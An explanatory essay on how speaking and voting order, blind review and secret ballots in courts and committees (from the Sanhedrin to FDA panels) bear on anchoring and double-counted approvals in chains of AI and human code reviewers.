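# Speaking and voting order in courts and committees, and its use in AI review chains

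## How an earlier verdict can change a later one

The speaking and voting order in a court or committee determines who gives an opinion first, who votes first, and how much each member knows of the others' views beforehand. Some courts make the most junior judge speak or vote before the senior ones. Other bodies have all members vote at once or in secret. These rules address the concern that a member who has just heard a colleague's conclusion may give a different answer than they would have reached alone, leaving the body with fewer independent judgments than votes.

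The same problem now arises in software. Companies use large language models (LLMs, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text) to score, classify or approve work, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge. Developers use the verdicts of LLM judges to compare models, filter training data and reward models during training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case as ŷ = J(x, C), where the judge J takes an item x and a context C and returns a verdict ŷ. The context usually holds grading criteria, perhaps with a reference answer or some examples, but the formula also allows it to contain someone else's verdict on x.

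### A code change and its three reviewers

A review chain is a series of reviewers, human or AI, who judge the same item one after another. For example, a small, cheap model might first read a change to a shop's payment software and return "approve" or "reject", with a score out of five and a line of reasons. A larger, more capable model reads the change next, and a final approver, either an engineer or a third model, decides whether it goes into the product. In this example, the change has a flaw: when a payment times out, the program can charge the customer's card twice. The small model misses the flaw and approves the change with a score of four and a note that the retry logic looks correct. The larger model would have caught the flaw on its own, but it may miss it after reading that note.

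Working chains look much like this one. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which a change passes through eligibility rules, a machine-learned risk score, an LLM reviewer and a set of automatic checks. The LLM reviewer can accept a change only if it reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and finds no sign of risk. The paper reports that the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and added more than 331,000 of them to the codebase. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a longer chain at the AI company Anthropic. A second AI agent reads the change in a fresh context before anyone opens a pull request, the formal proposal to merge it. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve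 the change.

The last approver can be an AI. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The reviewer may also be the same system that wrote the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review paid for the survey, so the figure is rough.

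Earlier verdicts easily reach later reviewers, often without anyone deciding that they should. The review tool in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* posts its findings on the pull request as a summary comment and notes on particular lines, where the next reader will come across them. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) list less obvious paths in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. A score can remain as a tag on a revised submission, a label passed between stages, or a leftover from the model's own previous round of evaluation. Yet designers tend to assume that each judgment is independent of earlier ones.

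### Order, visibility and names

The designer of a procedure can choose separately who speaks first, who votes first, whether members can see earlier votes, and whether anyone ever learns who cast each vote. Discussions of procedure often conflate these four choices.

A committee can use one order for speaking, when members give reasons, and another for voting, when they commit to an answer. For example, the newest member can open the discussion even if votes are taken from the chair downwards. In a junior-first order, which economists call anti-seniority order, members speak or vote from lowest to highest rank or ability, and a senior-first order is the reverse. The payment-software chain is junior-first by ability, since the small model goes before the large one. If a committee applies the junior-first rule only to speaking, its most junior member gives an opinion before hearing anyone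 else's but has heard them all by the time of the vote.

Whether members can see earlier votes is separate from the order in which they vote. Under sequential voting, members vote one after another and each sees the earlier votes. Under simultaneous voting, all members commit to a vote before the chair reveals any of them, though the body may publish the votes afterwards. A blind reviewer cannot see earlier reviewers' verdicts, and if every reviewer is blind, their order hardly matters. Blind review can still follow a fixed order. The larger model can start an hour after the small one has finished and still review blind, as long as nobody puts the small model's verdict into its context.

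Voting procedures also differ in whether they reveal who cast each vote. In a secret ballot, nobody learns this, even afterwards. Simultaneous votes are often not secret, since members can write their votes on slips, turn the slips over together and sign them for the minutes. Votes can also be sequential but anonymous, as when a chair announces a running tally without saying who cast which vote. In a review chain, attribution depends on whether the larger model reads "approved" or "approved by the senior security reviewer", and whether the log records which model returned which verdict. A log that no reviewer opens before judging cannot influence a model's verdict, but a human voter may vote differently just from expecting their name to appear in the minutes.

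### Evidence, anchors, pressure and slack

An earlier verdict can influence a later reviewer in at least four ways. First, it is legitimate evidence. If the small model is usually right about payment code, its approval is a reason to think the change is sound, and a reviewer who ignores it loses useful information. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard (1955) called this informational influence, which means taking what another person says as evidence about reality. It becomes a problem when that evidence outweighs what the reviewer has found. Herding means voting with earlier voters against one's own assessment, and it can be reasonable for an individual. In an information cascade, a run of voters each rationally ignore their private evidence and copy the earlier votes. In simple mathematical models, a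 few matching votes are enough to start a cascade.

Anchoring is the pull of a judgment towards a value or verdict seen beforehand, even an uninformative one. The standard demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the wheel give 10, and 45 among those who had seen 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the value in front of them and adjust away from it, but not far enough. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a rough equivalent with LLM judges by attaching randomly drawn low scores to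 fixed texts, and seven of the eight models they tested marked the texts down.

Pressure changes what people are willing to say, whatever they privately believe. In the psychologist Asch's conformity experiments (1956), a lone subject had to answer publicly just after a group of peers had given a wrong answer. The task, matching the length of a line, was easy, so the subject should have had little to learn from the others' answers. But a subject might still have reasoned that several people were unlikely to all be wrong, and would then have been responding to information rather than pressure.

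Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the effect of other people's answers as evidence from the effect of social pressure by keeping the wrong answers the same and changing the social setting. Their 101 students each faced 24 unanimous wrong answers, from people in the room or from lights on a panel. Students who sat face to face with the others gave the same wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Those who sat behind partitions and answered by push-button did so 5.92 times. The average rose to 12.47 when students behind the same partitions believed that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. The answers on the panel were no better as evidence than before, but each student now owed something to the others. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned a feeling of obligation without being asked about it.

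In another variation, which bears directly on review chains, some students wrote down their own answer before they learned the others'. Their errors fell to 1.67 face to face and 1.37 behind the partitions. The experimenters had told them not to sign the sheet and that nobody would collect it, but Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the students still treated it as a public commitment, because writing on an erasable pad that clearly nobody else would read reduced errors less.

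All of these were groups of equals. When members differ in rank, a junior judge or engineer may also worry that contradicting a senior one will hurt their chances of promotion.

An earlier verdict can also make a later reviewer try less hard. Psychologists use the term social loafing for the drop in effort when a person does a task in a team instead of alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half double-checked boards that they believed a robot had already marked for faults. The robot's marks were perfect for three rounds, but in the fourth it missed five defects. On average, students working alone found 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered nearly all of each board and rated their own effort as high. The researchers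 concluded that the second group probably kept looking but attended less to what they saw, so timing the inspections might not have revealed the problem.

A second inspector's effort depends a lot on how good the first inspector seems to be. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) deliberately gave second inspectors the marks of a highly reliable first one, because earlier studies had found no loafing after a moderately reliable partner, and some had found that a poor partner makes people work harder. Programmers ration their effort similarly. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 41% of developers reported first judging whether a change needed their review yet, or at all, from signs such as how many other reviews it had and how deep they went. That is sensible for a busy engineer, but it means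 that a long, careless first review can prevent a second one.

### Reviewers with no career to protect

Pressure to defer may affect AI reviewers too, even though a language model has no career or colleagues to consider. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of an AI system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, notes that models tend to agree with views stated in their prompts, and compares this with automation bias, the human habit of deferring to automated aids. A model trained on human writing, and then on human approval of its answers, could plausibly reproduce deference to a "senior reviewer" or a unanimous panel without any of the motives that produce it in people.

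It is easier to argue that the other routes apply to an AI judge. The information route applies almost by definition, since the judge can use whatever is in C. Anchoring in people does not seem to depend on ambition or fear, and the wheel-of-fortune experiment involved no threat, so having no career would not protect an AI judge from anchoring.

It is less clear whether an earlier verdict affects an AI judge's effort. A model does not get bored, but some AI judges run their own checks before giving a verdict, by executing the code or looking up documentation. You and colleagues point out that the number of steps may be fixed in advance or may depend on what turns up along the way. In the second case, a judge might stop sooner if its context already contains an approval. Experiments on models are needed to find out whether any of this happens in practice, and how strongly, because reasoning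 about a model's possible motives cannot settle it.

### Why agreement can prove less than it seems to

The final approver in the payment example sees two approvals. How much weight they deserve depends on what information the larger model had when it gave the second one.

In a made-up example, half of all proposed changes are sound, each model working alone gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and the models' errors are independent. One approval raises the odds that a change is sound from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A second approval, from a reviewer that has not seen the first verdict, multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:1, or about 94%.

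Now let the larger model see the first verdict, and suppose that it copies that verdict half the time and judges for itself the other half. After an approval by the small model, it will approve a sound change with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and a flawed one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Its approval therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The total is 6:1, or about 86%. In general, for a reviewer who copies with probability c and is otherwise right with probability p, the multiplier is

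(c + (1 − c)p) / (c + (1 − c)(1 − p)),

which falls to 1 when c reaches 1. A reviewer who always copies adds nothing, though the record still shows two approvals.

Unlike an approval, a rejection is equally strong evidence whether or not the reviewer has seen an earlier approval. In the same example, the larger model, having seen an approval, rejects a sound change with probability 0.1 and a flawed one with probability 0.4. A blind reviewer rejects more often, but in the same one-to-four ratio.

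A larger model that sees a smaller model's report and weighs it sensibly may be right more often than it would be without the report. But its verdict then already takes the smaller model's verdict into account, so an approver who adds up the two verdicts counts the smaller model's twice.

Hiding the verdicts removes this double counting, but reviewers can still make the same mistakes without seeing each other's work. These correlated errors make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. In the example, each model working alone approves 20% of flawed changes. Together they let through 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if the same flaws fool both, in which case the second review catches nothing the first missed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats independence as a property to test, using the correlation between judges' errors and the improvement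 from pooling several judges into a jury. Lecture slides from UT Austin on checking one model's code with another address the two problems separately, with a reviewer that starts afresh from the code to avoid the influence of the author's diagnosis, and a reviewer from a different model family to counter a blind spot shared across one family.

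## Courts in which the junior member speaks or votes first

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law that rabbis compiled around 200 CE, sets two speaking orders for judges. In disputes about money and questions of ritual purity, the greatest judge gives an opinion first. In capital cases, which required a court of twenty-three, the first opinions come from "the side", the benches where the lowest-ranking judges sat. Danby's *Tractate Sanhedrin* (1919) calls the first speaker in money and purity cases "the eldest", while other translations use "the greatest". Seniority could therefore mean age or learning, and later courts have also had to choose how to decide who counts as junior.

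### Capital cases in the Sanhedrin

Speaking order was one of about ten differences between capital and money cases, and most of the others plainly favour the accused. In Danby's translation, argument in a capital case must begin with reasons for acquittal. A majority of one is enough to acquit, but conviction takes a majority of two. The judges may change a conviction to an acquittal but not the reverse, and a judge who has argued for acquittal cannot then argue for conviction. The court can acquit on the day of the trial but must wait until the next day to convict.

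Junior-first order fits less neatly into this list because, on its face, it favours neither verdict. A senior judge who believes the accused is innocent also has to wait until the end to say so. The order helps the accused only if a senior judge's early call for conviction would hurt them more than an early call for acquittal would help them. But combined with the rule about opening arguments, it lets a junior judge with doubts voice them before a senior judge has called for conviction.

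The judges sat in a semicircle so that they could see one another, and two scribes recorded each side's arguments. Because the proceedings were otherwise open, a junior judge who gave an opinion before hearing those of senior colleagues could still face their disapproval afterwards.

In the Talmud, the record of later rabbis' debates about the Mishnah, the rabbis looked to scripture to explain why junior judges speak first. In Hadran's *Sanhedrin 36*, a translation of the page, Rav Aha bar Pappa cites Exodus 23:2, which forbids answering *al riv* ("in a dispute"). The same consonants can spell *al rav*. Read that way, the verse forbids answering the master, so the junior judges have to speak before he does. Rabbi Yohanan preferred a precedent. When David set out to punish a man called Nabal, he had his men put on their swords before he put on his own.

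The verse alone could hardly have settled the speaking order, since the Jerusalem Talmud, a parallel compilation, records three different readings of it. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi, the editor of the Mishnah, reads it as an instruction to speak only before the greatest judge, while Rabbi Yose ben Hanina reads it as an instruction to speak only after him. Rav, a judge of the next generation, took it as a command not to answer "even after a hundred". The translator's note on Sefaria explains that a judge should hold to an opinion against a hundred others unless they convince him that he was wrong. Rav's reading comes close to a ban on herding and has no bearing on speaking order.

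The practical reason comes from commentators. According to the translator's note, the most respected judge speaks last so that his authority does not sway the junior members. A modern commentary on the Mishnah, also on Sefaria, gives a similar reason. Hadran's English version makes the stronger claim that no judge would acquit if the greatest judge called for conviction. An editor added those words to the original, but another passage on the same page of Talmud suggests the same thing.

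In that passage, Rav recalls that the judges in Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi's court used to begin with him, although he was one of the junior members. The Steinsaltz Center's *Sanhedrin 36a-b* (2017) points out that Jewish courts no longer tried capital cases by then, so these must have been ordinary cases, in which the greatest judge should have spoken first. The rabbis answered that this court began from the side, with its junior members, in every case. They added that nobody since Moses had combined as much learning and worldly power as Rabbi Yehuda, which suggests that nobody would have dissented after hearing him. The Steinsaltz Center also suggests that his court was making law for future generations, so its ordinary cases deserved the care of a capital trial. The first explanation makes the right order depend on how far the senior member outranks the rest, while the second makes it depend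 on how serious a mistake would be.

Rabbi Abbahu's ruling on an ox that has killed a person fits the second account. The court needs twenty-three judges, as it would for a human defendant, but otherwise follows the procedure for money cases, so the greatest judge presumably speaks first.

Rav's recollection is also the only first-hand account in this material. The Mishnah's editor worked after Jewish courts had stopped trying capital cases, so its rules for those cases are better evidence of what the rabbis thought a fair trial needed than of how trials ran.

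### When a teacher and student count as one

Changing the speaking order does not remove the influence of a senior judge who taught the junior one how to think. A rule in the Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah, instead changes how their votes are counted. A teacher and student on the same court, or a father and son, have two votes in questions of purity but only one between them in money cases, capital cases, cases punishable by lashes and decisions about the calendar. Hadran's editors explain that the court assumes the student will merely echo the teacher.

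Errors can be correlated even when the student speaks first. A student who hasn't heard the teacher's view of the case can still agree with him because of a belief they have shared for years.

Rav nevertheless held that a man may teach his student and then judge capital cases alongside him. To reconcile this with the Tosefta, the rabbis in the Talmud explained that Rav meant students like Rav Kahana and Rav Asi, who needed his knowledge of the legal traditions but not his reasoning. Two judges who relied on the same sources could therefore count separately, provided that each could work out the implications alone.

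The test is sensible, but it doesn't protect against a shared error. If Rav had remembered a tradition wrongly, all three men would have applied the wrong rule. The test also counts a student's vote either fully or not at all. A student who follows his teacher half the time adds something, but less than a full vote, like the reviewer in the payment example who sometimes copied.

### Piso's question to Tiberius

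The Roman historian Tacitus, writing some decades before the Mishnah, described the same problem in the Roman Senate. In *Annals* 1.74, the Senate is trying a provincial governor, Granius Marcellus, for treason when the emperor Tiberius loses his temper and announces that he will vote too, openly and under oath. A senator, Gnaeus Piso, asks him when he will vote. If Tiberius votes first, Piso can follow him, but if he votes last, Piso is afraid of disagreeing with him by accident. Tiberius relents and lets the senators acquit Marcellus of treason.

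The first half of Piso's question is the usual argument for making the senior member wait, and the second half is an argument that waiting may not be enough. A junior member who expects to suffer for disagreeing will try to guess the senior member's opinion, which was easy in this case because the whole Senate had just heard the outburst. Speaking first keeps a junior member from using the senior member's opinion as evidence, but it does much less to reduce the pressure to agree if the senior member can see afterwards who disagreed.

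### Voting order in Germany and Austria

Under section 197 of Germany's *Courts Constitution Act* (1975), as translated by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, lay judges, who are members of the public, vote before professional judges. Lay judges vote from youngest to oldest, and professional judges vote from shortest to longest service. The presiding judge votes last. If the court has a reporting judge, who prepares the case for the others, that judge votes first. A leaflet for lay judges from the Landgericht Bremen, a regional court, confirms that the reporting judge votes even before the lay judges.

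Section 197 states no reason for its rule, but two books give one for a nearly identical rule in the East German code of criminal procedure. A legal commentary, *Strafprozessrecht DDR Lehrkommentar StPO* (1968), says that judges whose position or experience gives them more authority vote later to protect the independence of the others. A textbook, *Strafverfahrensrecht Lehrbuch DDR* (1977), makes the stronger claim that the order rules out any possibility that younger judges will follow the views of older ones, or lay judges those of professionals. This is the obvious reason for such a rule, though East Germany is an unlikely source on judicial independence and neither book is evidence of what the drafters of section 197 intended.

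The textbook's claim is too strong, and the commentary shows why. Judges deliberate before they vote, and in East Germany the presiding judge decided in what order they spoke. A presiding judge who opened the discussion with a firm view therefore revealed their own vote before anyone else had voted, even though they formally voted last. The German Act allows this too. Under section 194 the presiding judge leads the deliberations, puts the questions and collects the votes. Section 197 covers only the voting, so lay judges can form a view without the presiding judge's influence only if the presiding judge holds back during the deliberations.

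In Austrian criminal courts, lay judges also vote before professionals and the presiding judge votes last, but the other professional judges vote in order from longest-serving to newest, according to JUSLINE's *§ 40 StPO Vorsitz und Abstimmung in den Senaten*, a page from an online law database. JUSLINE's *§ 5 OGHG Senate* gives a similar rule for the Austrian Supreme Court, where the reporting judge votes first, then the others from senior to junior, then the presiding judge. Legislators in both countries put the presiding judge, who runs the discussion, last, but they differed on whether junior judges should vote before senior ones.

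### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (1976), which decides disputes between states, adopted a much longer procedure in a resolution on its internal judicial practice. After the hearings, the president outlines the issues the court must decide. Judges can comment, add issues and give first impressions, in the order they ask to speak. Each judge then sends all the others a note with tentative answers and reasons. After reading the notes, the judges state their views in turn, normally from the most junior to the most senior. A small committee drafts the decision, the court goes through the draft twice, and the judges cast a final yes-or-no vote, again in inverse order of seniority.

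The resolution contains no reason for the order. The order can do little to protect the most junior judge from senior colleagues' influence, because by the time it applies, that judge has already heard the president's account of the issues and read every senior colleague's note. By the final vote, the judges have also seen drafts of one another's dissents.

The notes probably do more for independence than the speaking order does, since each judge commits to reasons in writing, much as some of Deutsch and Gerard's students did with their answers. But the resolution does not require the court to hold back the early notes until the last one is in, so a judge who writes slowly could read the president's note before finishing their own.

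### The UK Supreme Court

In the UK Supreme Court, the most junior justice speaks first. In *What do Supreme Court judges do all day?*, the court's president, Reed (2026), describes the meeting held immediately after each hearing. The justices, usually five, take turns saying whether they would allow or dismiss the appeal and summarising their reasons, starting with the most recently appointed. A general discussion follows, and justices sometimes change their minds. In the Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Jonathan Sumption talks to Celia Kitzinger about the work of a Supreme Court judge* (2025), Sumption, a former justice, calls these opening statements mini-judgments of about five minutes each.

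The first round works as a provisional vote, since it shows where the majority lies. The justices give their final positions later, in written judgments, after drafts have circulated among the panel. Reed reports that 92% of the court's judgments in 2025 were unanimous. This percentage does not separate agreement that existed before the discussion from agreement that developed during discussion and drafting.

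Reed describes the order but doesn't explain it. Sumption says the justices also exchange preliminary views about a quarter of an hour before the hearing, and keep the exchange short so that nobody becomes committed to a first impression before hearing the arguments. This guards against the influence of a judge's own earlier opinion, not a colleague's. In general, committing to a view early can help someone resist a good argument as easily as a wrong majority.

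### The US Supreme Court conference

When the nine justices of the US Supreme Court meet alone in conference, the Chief Justice speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority. *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (Alpern and Chen, 2021), a mathematical study of which order gives the most reliable verdicts, repeats a contrast that earlier economists drew between this court as senior-first and the Sanhedrin as junior-first. The contrast is slightly oversimplified, since the Sanhedrin's junior-first rule applied to capital cases.

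US Supreme Court justices have disagreed about whether the court's junior members once voted first. Tom Clark, who sat from 1949 to 1967, wrote that the Chief Justice spoke first in discussion but the most junior justice voted first, so that the juniors would not be influenced by their elders' votes. He traced the practice back to John Marshall, who became Chief Justice in 1801. William Rehnquist, who joined the court in 1972, called the story a myth and wrote that he had never seen it happen. The practice could have ended after Clark left and before Rehnquist joined, but Clark had no first-hand knowledge of what happened under Marshall.

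Even if Clark was right, voting first would have done little for the junior justices, because the newest justice would already have heard all eight senior colleagues explain their views.

### Reasons to let the senior member open

Respect is the oldest argument for senior-first order. Yose ben Hanina implies it when he reads Exodus to mean that nobody may argue until the greatest judge has spoken. The Mishnah also keeps senior-first order for everyday cases, which suggests that its compilers thought junior-first order had drawbacks.

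A more practical argument is that an experienced member can frame the case. Appeal judges often disagree about which question they are answering, and an experienced member can open by setting out the facts, naming the relevant precedents and setting aside arguments that lead nowhere. A newcomer who opens may spend five minutes on a point that everyone else considers settled.

But the person who frames a case does not have to be the first to give a verdict on it, or the most powerful person on the court. At the International Court of Justice, the president outlines the issues well before the judges formally declare their views. In Germany and Austria, the reporting judge votes first because of that judge's work on the file, regardless of rank. Neither arrangement is neutral, since a president can steer a decision by choosing the questions. The International Court's resolution partly accounts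 for this by letting any judge add or reword a question.

Senior-first order also saves time, which matters to a court with many cases. If each judge gives a five-minute mini-judgment, five judges take 25 minutes before any discussion begins, and nine take 45. If the Chief Justice instead opens with a full account, the later speakers can say that they agree and add only what they see differently. But when the sixth speaker says "I agree", the others cannot tell whether she would have reached the same result alone, because she has not stated her full reasons, to save time.

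| Body | Order of speaking | Order of voting | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanhedrin, capital cases | Side benches first; argument opens with acquittal | Same as speaking | Exodus 23:2 and David's example; commentators add that seniors would sway juniors |
| Jewish courts, money and purity cases | Greatest judge first | Same as speaking | None in the Mishnah |
| German courts | Presiding judge leads the discussion | Reporting judge, lay judges, professional judges from junior to senior, presiding judge | None in the Act; East German books on a similar rule cite judges' independence |
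| International Court of Justice (1976 resolution) | President outlines issues; judges later give views from junior to senior | Junior to senior | None in the resolution |
| UK Supreme Court | Newest justice first, then open discussion | Opening statements act as a provisional vote | None in Reed's account |
| US Supreme Court | Chief Justice first, then by seniority | Senior-first today; justices dispute whether it was once junior-first | Clark, for junior-first voting: to keep senior votes from influencing juniors |

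## Secret and simultaneous ballots

When junior members vote first, they vote before hearing their seniors' votes, but the seniors still hear theirs, so the pressure that worried Piso remains. Some bodies have dealt with this by hiding the votes instead of setting an order.

Lamb (1992), in *The Court-Martial Panel Member Selection Process*, writes that Roman jurors dropped their votes into an urn for the presiding judge to count, so that they could not unduly influence one another. Lamb adds that bribery, intimidation and the occasional murder of a juror were still not uncommon.

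### From the youngest officer to a written ballot

Rank is harder to ignore in a court-martial, which tries people in the armed forces, than in almost any other court. The members of the court wear their rank on their uniforms, and a junior member may have to obey a senior one outside the courtroom. The *British Articles of War* of 1765 required a general court-martial to have at least thirteen officers and the voting to begin "with the youngest". A death sentence needed nine votes, or two-thirds of the officers if more than thirteen sat.

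"Youngest" could refer to age or length of service. In 1786, a committee of the US Congress drafted a nearly identical rule without this ambiguity. *Report of Congressional Committee*, by St. Clair, Lee and Lawrance, proposed that voting begin with "the youngest in commission", meaning the officer who had received that rank most recently.

In both versions, the officers swore never to reveal how any particular member had voted, unless a court of law needed it as evidence. The oath kept the votes secret from outsiders, but the officers still heard one another's votes. When a lieutenant voted first, the colonel heard that vote before voting.

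Paper ballots replaced spoken votes gradually. The U.S. Army Court of Military Review's *United States v. Llewellyn* (1991) quotes the military lawyer William Winthrop, who wrote in 1886 that officers usually decided the verdict by written ballot. By then the American Articles of War included the junior-first rule, but Winthrop thought the reason for it hardly applied to written votes. The rule still mattered for questions that came up during the trial, because the officers decided those aloud.

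Congress kept both methods in the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the 1950 law that still governs American courts-martial. Article 51 required a secret written ballot on the verdict and sentence. If a member objected to certain legal rulings during the trial, the members settled the matter by a voice vote that began with the most junior. At a 1949 hearing, a congressman asked why the most junior voted first. Felix Larkin, a Defense Department lawyer, answered that junior members might be reluctant to differ from their superiors after hearing them vote.

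The voice vote stayed in the law long after it had lost most of its use. In 1968, Congress let military judges make final rulings on nearly all such questions, which left the voice vote only for courts-martial without a judge. By 1991, the Army's court knew of no Army case since 1968 that had gone ahead without a judge. Congress deleted the voice vote from Article 51 in a 2016 act that took effect in 2019, according to the notes to *Voting and rulings* in the United States Code.

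### Why the junior member counts the votes

Article 51 still gives the junior member a special task, counting the ballots. The president of the court, its senior member, checks the count and announces the result to the other members. Two Army appeal decisions, in 1989 and 1990, read this as another protection against the influence of rank.

The *Llewellyn* court disagreed. The trial judge had told the members to vote by secret written ballot and not to use their rank to influence one another, but forgot to tell them that the junior member should collect and count the votes. The defendant argued that this had removed an important protection. The appeal judges called the counting "ministerial", a clerical chore, and upheld the conviction. In the 1949 hearing, a congressional aide had explained that the court needed a "leg-boy" and always gave the job to the junior member.

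Most of the protection comes from the secrecy of the ballot. Having the junior member count the slips seems to add little, because the president checks the same slips and could recognise someone's handwriting. Having the junior member collect them may help a little, since a colonel who took each slip by hand would know whose it was.

Under the *Rules for Courts-Martial*, members must not use superior rank to control one another's judgment. They discuss the case fully and then vote by secret ballot, and three-quarters of them must vote guilty to convict. They can vote again only if they first approve a reconsideration, also by secret ballot.

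The rules on discussion and voting set no speaking order, so a colonel can open the discussion by arguing for conviction before the lieutenants fill in their ballots. The secret ballot removes the lieutenants' fear of being found out, but a persuasive or merely confident speech can still affect their judgment. Deutsch and Gerard's students were similarly swayed by the group's wrong answers while sitting behind partitions.

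A ballot also does not affect who sits on the panel. Commanders have traditionally chosen the members, so they could in principle favour officers likely to convict. *Executive Order 14130* (2024) addresses this by requiring random selection of qualified members as far as practicable.

### Simultaneous votes at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hides votes for a much shorter time. It asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions, such as whether to approve a drug. The experts meet and vote in public. Until July 2007, they voted aloud in turn, passing a microphone along the table.

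Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, studied the transcripts of 13 drug meetings from the last two and a half years of this procedure, in which members cast 737 votes on 38 questions. One problem was that members kept adding conditions to their votes. In February 2005, a committee considered whether the anti-inflammatory drug Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn the year before, should go back on the market. Seventeen of the 32 members voted yes, but one meant yes at a lower dose, another meant yes only for children, and two more wanted unspecified restrictions. Without the first two, the yes side would have had 15 of the 32 votes, less than a majority.

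When members vote aloud in turn, the conditions they attach to their votes can also change what later voters think they are voting on. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives this as one reason to stop voting in turn. Another is "momentum", the risk that a run of similar votes sways those yet to vote, perhaps without their noticing, and especially in front of a passionate audience. The FDA cited two papers on the theory of herding to support the concern about momentum but gave no figures from its own meetings. The committees publish full transcripts, so researchers can compare votes from before and after the change.

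The FDA recommends that the chair first draw out everyone's views, including those of nonvoting members, so that anything that might change a vote comes up beforehand. Members can ask what the question means before voting begins but not during the vote. They then vote at the same time, by raising hands, holding up cards or writing on ballots. Soon afterwards, someone reads each member's name and vote into the public record, and members can explain their choices. If the question was unclear, the chair can reword it and hold another vote. The FDA still lists this guidance as final.

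A show of hands is not fully simultaneous. According to Urfalino and Costa, the chair asked for the yes votes first, then the no votes, then the abstentions. An undecided member could see how many hands went up for yes before voting. The committees switched to voting machines in 2009, which prevented this.

Simultaneous voting also prevents members from learning from one another's votes. At another meeting in 2005, on a warning label for the drug formoterol, a member reasonably switched from no to yes because colleagues had since voiced the reservation behind the original no. Under the new procedure, this member would have to hear the reservation during the discussion, so a simultaneous vote needs a thorough discussion first. However, that discussion may also reveal how most members intend to vote.

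Asking members to explain their votes afterwards preserves some of their reasons, though perhaps not many. Urfalino and Costa found that under the old procedure members often gave no explanation, and that those who did usually mentioned a single point without saying why it outweighed the others. An explanation given after a public vote may also partly defend that vote.

### Hiding votes from colleagues and from the public

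The FDA hides each vote from the other members only until all of them have voted. This prevents copying, and a review chain can do the same by holding back the small model's verdict until the larger one has returned its own. The FDA's method also keeps members accountable, since everyone learns who voted for what. But it does little for a member who fears disapproval, because a vote against an influential colleague is read aloud a few minutes later.

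Article 51 keeps members' votes permanently secret from their colleagues. A lieutenant can vote to acquit without the colonel learning of it, as long as the lieutenant did not argue for acquittal too openly. But secrecy means that nobody can ask members to justify their votes, including those who voted out of prejudice or did not follow the evidence. Even if a member's faulty reasoning came to light, the *Rules for Courts-Martial* would not count it as grounds for challenging the verdict. Secrecy also prevents anyone from keeping a record of which members tend to be right, which a body would need to choose better members or give some of them more weight.

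The British officers' oath of 1765 kept votes secret from the public but not from colleagues. It protected an officer from a defendant's angry friends, or from a general who had wanted a different result, but not from the senior officers in the room. Modern American courts-martial also keep votes from outsiders. The president of the court is not supposed to announce the count, and outsiders may not question members about their votes except in a few circumstances, such as suspected pressure from commanders. This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking for bias. At the Vioxx meeting, the votes were public. The *New York Times* later commissioned a study of the members' finances, which found that ten of the 32 had ties to drug companies, and anyone could compare those ties with the votes.

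### Why the army hides votes that the FDA publishes

The FDA dismissed secret ballots in a single sentence, because it wanted the public to understand each expert's opinion and know whose it was. Urfalino and Costa found no other discussion of secret voting in the agency's documents, or even among its critics, so they tried to work out why everyone took open voting for granted.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham favoured open voting in general because public opinion keeps voters to their duty. He made an exception where voters had more to fear from particular people than the public had to gain by watching. He thought a secret ballot helped against bribes and threats, because the person behind them could not tell whether the voter had obeyed, but made no difference when the voter stood to gain from the result itself.

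A doctor who runs clinical trials for a drug company may worry that the company will stop hiring doctors who vote against its products. A secret ballot would free this doctor to vote honestly. A doctor who owns shares in the company, however, profits from an approval whether or not the vote is secret, and secrecy would only make the conflict of interest harder to spot. Urfalino and Costa argue that the FDA and its critics both prefer open votes because they see experts' ties to industry as shared interests, like the shareholder's. In a court-martial, the main worry is that junior officers depend on senior ones, and a secret ballot is the right remedy for that.

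Urfalino and Costa acknowledge that this is a reconstruction, and real ties are harder to separate. They suggest that a doctor who depends on a company for long enough will probably come to share its interests. The FDA's rules did not distinguish between the two kinds of tie. Officials added up a member's income from shares, consulting and other work, and normally excluded anyone whose total was above $50,000.

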